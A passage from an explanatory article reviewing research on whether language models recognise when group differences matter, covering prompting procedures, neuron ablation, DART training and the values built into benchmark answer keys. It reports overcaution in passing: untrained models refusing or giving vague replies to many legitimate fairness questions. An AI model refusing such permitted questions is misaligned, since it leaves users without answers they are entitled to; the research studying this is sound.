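Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tried that milder instruction on newer models. On the affirmative action questions, GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware fell from 76.8% to 4.8% and its CtxtAware rose from 58% to 100%, a pattern like that of the cautious model in the table. The effect wasn't universal, since GLM-5.1 rose from 13.1% to 50.5% on the questions about harmful remarks.

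Instructions in the other direction didn't solve the problem either. When Wang and colleagues reminded models that fair treatment need not be identical treatment, the models differentiated between groups more often, whether or not they should have. DiffAware rose on the questions of value, but CtxtAware generally fell.

### An easier question in place of a hard one

Zhang and colleagues dispute the usual reading of these results, that models lack difference awareness. They borrow an idea from psychology, that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A model asked about affirmative action has to work out whether the groups differ in a way that matters and what follows from that. Treating everyone the same is easier, so the model may fall back on it even though it could do better.

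Their remedy splits the question in two. The prompt first describes two principles from the philosopher John Rawls: everyone should have equal basic liberties, and inequalities should benefit the least advantaged.

1. The model decides whether group membership is relevant to the question, and answers only "liberty" (it isn't) or "difference" (it is).
2. The model then answers the original question, with its first answer still in view.

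Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on the four normative parts, comparing the two-stage procedure with four alternatives: asking directly, asking the model to reconsider, giving the two principles without the first step, and giving two solved examples from the same dataset. The two-stage procedure gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, and the solved examples gave the highest in 10 of the remaining 12.

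DiffAware alone can't show that the models got better at judging when group differences matter, because a model that differentiates between groups too readily also scores well on it. The next table averages the results over the ten models.

| Questions about | DiffAware, direct | DiffAware, two-stage | CtxtAware, direct | CtxtAware, two-stage | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
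| Harmful assumptions | 33.0% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 48.0% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Harmful remarks | 24.1% | 53.2% | 87.2% | 85.5% | 60.0% | 71.9% |
| Affirmative action | 56.8% | 85.0% | 60.6% | 53.8% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Cultural appropriation | 42.9% | 54.3% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The procedure helped on the two datasets about harm. On affirmative action, it had the best DiffAware for all ten models, but accuracy didn't change because the models gained 28 points where the group mattered and lost about as much where it didn't. Part of the gain in DiffAware also came from the wording, since the two principles raised the average to 67.8% without the first step. A sentence about benefiting the least advantaged nearly gives away the answer to a question about affirmative action.

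The problem appears in the first stage. Half of the questions in each dataset call for the label "difference", but five of the ten models gave that label to every question about affirmative action. Kimi-K2.6 did nearly the reverse on cultural appropriation, choosing "difference" for 0.05% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut has moved from the decision to the first stage instead of disappearing. The result also counts heavily against their theory, because a model that always answers "difference" gives no evidence that it can tell when the group matters, which was the ability in dispute.

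Better labels would help only with some questions. Zhang and colleagues replaced each model's first answer with the correct label, or with the opposite one, and left the second stage unchanged. On affirmative action, average accuracy was 76.9% with correct labels and 38.2% with opposite ones. On harmful assumptions it was 41.0% and 38.9%, so the label hardly mattered. Qwen3-8B's DiffAware on harmful remarks was lower with correct labels (4.9%) than with opposite ones (11.2%). Perhaps "liberty" and "difference" suit a question about job programmes but don't help a model much in judging which of two insults is worse.

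Another, simpler explanation for the poor direct answers is that the models had to reply with a single letter, so they had no room to work anything out. A useful comparison would let them reason freely before answering, without the two stages.

### Removing the neurons behind each choice

Zhang and colleagues used the same label swap to study the neurons in seven open-weight models. They ran each question twice, once with the correct label and once with the opposite one, and compared every neuron's activation just before the model answered. They linked neurons that were more active after the "difference" label to difference awareness, and those more active after the "liberty" label to equal treatment.

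They then gave each model the correct label and switched off the 100 neurons in each layer that they had most strongly linked to it. On the affirmative action questions, removing the difference-awareness neurons cut DiffAware by 17.11% on average (14.2 percentage points). Removing the equal-treatment neurons cut the corresponding score, the share of equal-treatment questions answered "the same", by 34.89% (20.4 points). Removing the same number of random neurons lowered the scores by only 1.4 and 0.4 points.

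The random control rules out general damage, but the models may simply have lost information about the label they had just received, because Zhang and colleagues chose the neurons for their reaction to that label. One could check this by repeating the procedure with two meaningless labels, or by switching off the same neurons when the model answers directly, without a label.

They also report that when models answered directly, the equal-treatment neurons were more active than the other set on over 70% of questions in six of the seven models. This is their main internal evidence that equal treatment is the default, but the models' behaviour fits that claim less well. On affirmative action questions where the correct answer was "the same", Qwen2.5-7B, one of the six, picked a group about 85% of the time.

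Even with these doubts, the ablation gives reason for caution about removing bias by deleting neurons. An engineer who deletes neurons because they respond to group differences may remove some that the model needs to accommodate a hijab, and a benchmark that rewards equal treatment would show only an improvement. The experiment also doesn't provide a general method for choosing which neurons to delete, because Zhang and colleagues chose a new set for each question, already knowing the correct label. Over 2,000 questions, the sets for difference awareness covered about 45,700 distinct neurons per model.

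In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) found a related limit when they tried to delete racial bias itself. They asked Llama 3 8B what to offer a seller for various products, and it suggested prices 0.59 standard deviations lower when the seller had a name common among Black Americans. They then switched off neurons that were influential for Black names but not for White ones.

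| Where the deleted neurons came from | Remaining gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No deletion | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| Other products | −0.20 |
| Other situations, such as finance and leisure | −0.37 |

Deleting neurons removed almost all of the gap in the situation used to choose them, but under 40% when the neurons came from other situations. Ma and colleagues conclude that there is no universal "bias neuron". They checked for side effects by counting how many prices stayed within the original range, and at least 98% did. That check doesn't measure whether the model can still tell when race matters, so it would make sense to add the two scores from Wang and colleagues.

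Amplifying knowledge about bias seems to generalise better than deletion does. In KnowBias, Pan and colleagues amplified neurons they had found using only questions about race, and Llama 3.2 3B's StereoSet score for gender rose from 70.0 to 85.5. The score for religion rose less, from 62.0 to 67.8. This is only weak evidence that amplifying generalises better, because the two experiments measure different things.

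### Training on the labels

Models are bad at the first stage, so one could train them on it. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the questions from Wang and colleagues. The trained model writes a few sentences on whether a correct answer requires recognising a difference between the groups, then gives a yes or no. It doesn't answer the question itself.

Before training, Llama 3 8B answered yes 88.6% of the time, though yes was correct for only 50.2% of the questions. The first stage of the two-stage procedure was similarly lopsided. A larger model, DeepSeek-Chat, then wrote explanations for 4,800 questions after seeing the correct labels, and Llama was trained on these explanations. After a later repair step, overall accuracy had risen from 39.0% to 68.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions where the group didn't matter, where accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%.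 On the other questions it stayed at about 65%. Some of the improvement came from giving answers that could be scored, because more than a quarter of the untrained model's replies were refusals or too vague to score.

The trained model scored 97% on the questions of value alone, but those questions contain clues unrelated to fairness, which makes the score less impressive.

- In the affirmative action part, every question that calls for different treatment concerns an occupation paying more than 1.25 times the median wage, and every other question one paying less than 0.85 times the median. A model could get the label right from the pay alone.
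- In the part on harmful remarks, the two kinds of question come from different sources. One consists of offensive posts and the other of bland sentences, many of them about actors and politicians.
- The part on cultural appropriation has only 67 scenarios of each kind, rephrased until there are 1,000 questions.

Wang and colleagues intended the benchmark for evaluation, and these clues are a good reason not to train on it. A set of 280 open-ended questions from medicine, law, policy and education is a better test of the trained model. After training, the share of suitable responses to these questions rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

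Training on the explanations made the model's answers more accurate but some of its own explanations more harmful. When asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics in hiring a director of religious education, the untrained model wrongly but harmlessly replied that only qualifications should count. The trained model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. An automated judge found the new explanation more harmful than the old one in 435 of 1,624 test cases.

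In the repair step, DeepSeek-Chat wrote safer explanations for those cases, and training the model on them cut the number to 119. But the cases came from the test questions, so this drop was measured on questions the model had already trained on. The accuracy gain doesn't have this problem, because the model had reached 68.2% before the repair.

A natural next step would be to use such a model in the first stage of the two-stage procedure. The swapped labels suggest that this could help a lot with affirmative action and very little with harmful assumptions.

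### Whose answers count as correct

Supporters of equal treatment can accept the descriptive half of the benchmark, because the law does treat a hijab differently from a baseball cap. They have good reason to reject much of the normative half. The affirmative action questions rest on the view that affirmative action is necessary to correct for past discrimination in employment. If Black Americans hold less than three quarters of their expected share of a well-paid occupation, the benchmark's correct answer is to make a greater effort to recruit them. Somebody who thinks employers should never consider race would choose "no effort for either group" every time and get a DiffAware score of zero.

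Wang and colleagues argue that answering this way ignores discrimination that still shapes who gets good jobs, and treats merit as the only thing that counts. An opponent can reply that a group's low share of an occupation doesn't prove what caused it, and that a programme for one race helps some people who never faced a barrier while passing over others who did. A person could also take a position in between, since some of the questions ask only about extra career services, which someone who rejects racial preferences in hiring might welcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see no need for affirmative action tend to be more prejudiced, but that correlation can't show whether the position is right.

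The answers also don't follow from a general principle that underrepresented groups deserve help. Wang and colleagues left out questions where a dominant group is underrepresented, and questions where a disadvantaged group is underrepresented in a low-paid job, because they considered both more controversial. They are open about all this, encourage users to pick the parts whose values they share, and advise against averaging across parts.

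GPT-5.6-Luna's results on affirmative action show how much the scores depend on the answer key. Its DiffAware was 89.7% with the two-stage procedure and 4.8% with the instruction to be unbiased. Its accuracy was 52% both times, because it nearly always differentiated between groups with the two-stage procedure and almost never did with the instruction. If "no effort for either group" were the correct answer to every question, the two-stage procedure would score at most 12%, and the instruction to be unbiased could score as much as 98%.

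Zhang and colleagues used only the normative parts, because a wrong answer to a factual question may just reflect missing knowledge. That is sensible, but it means the 28 wins out of 40 all depend on contestable answers. A model trained on the same labels learns the values behind them along with the skill. An engineer can at least report the factual parts separately and score the normative parts under more than one answer key.
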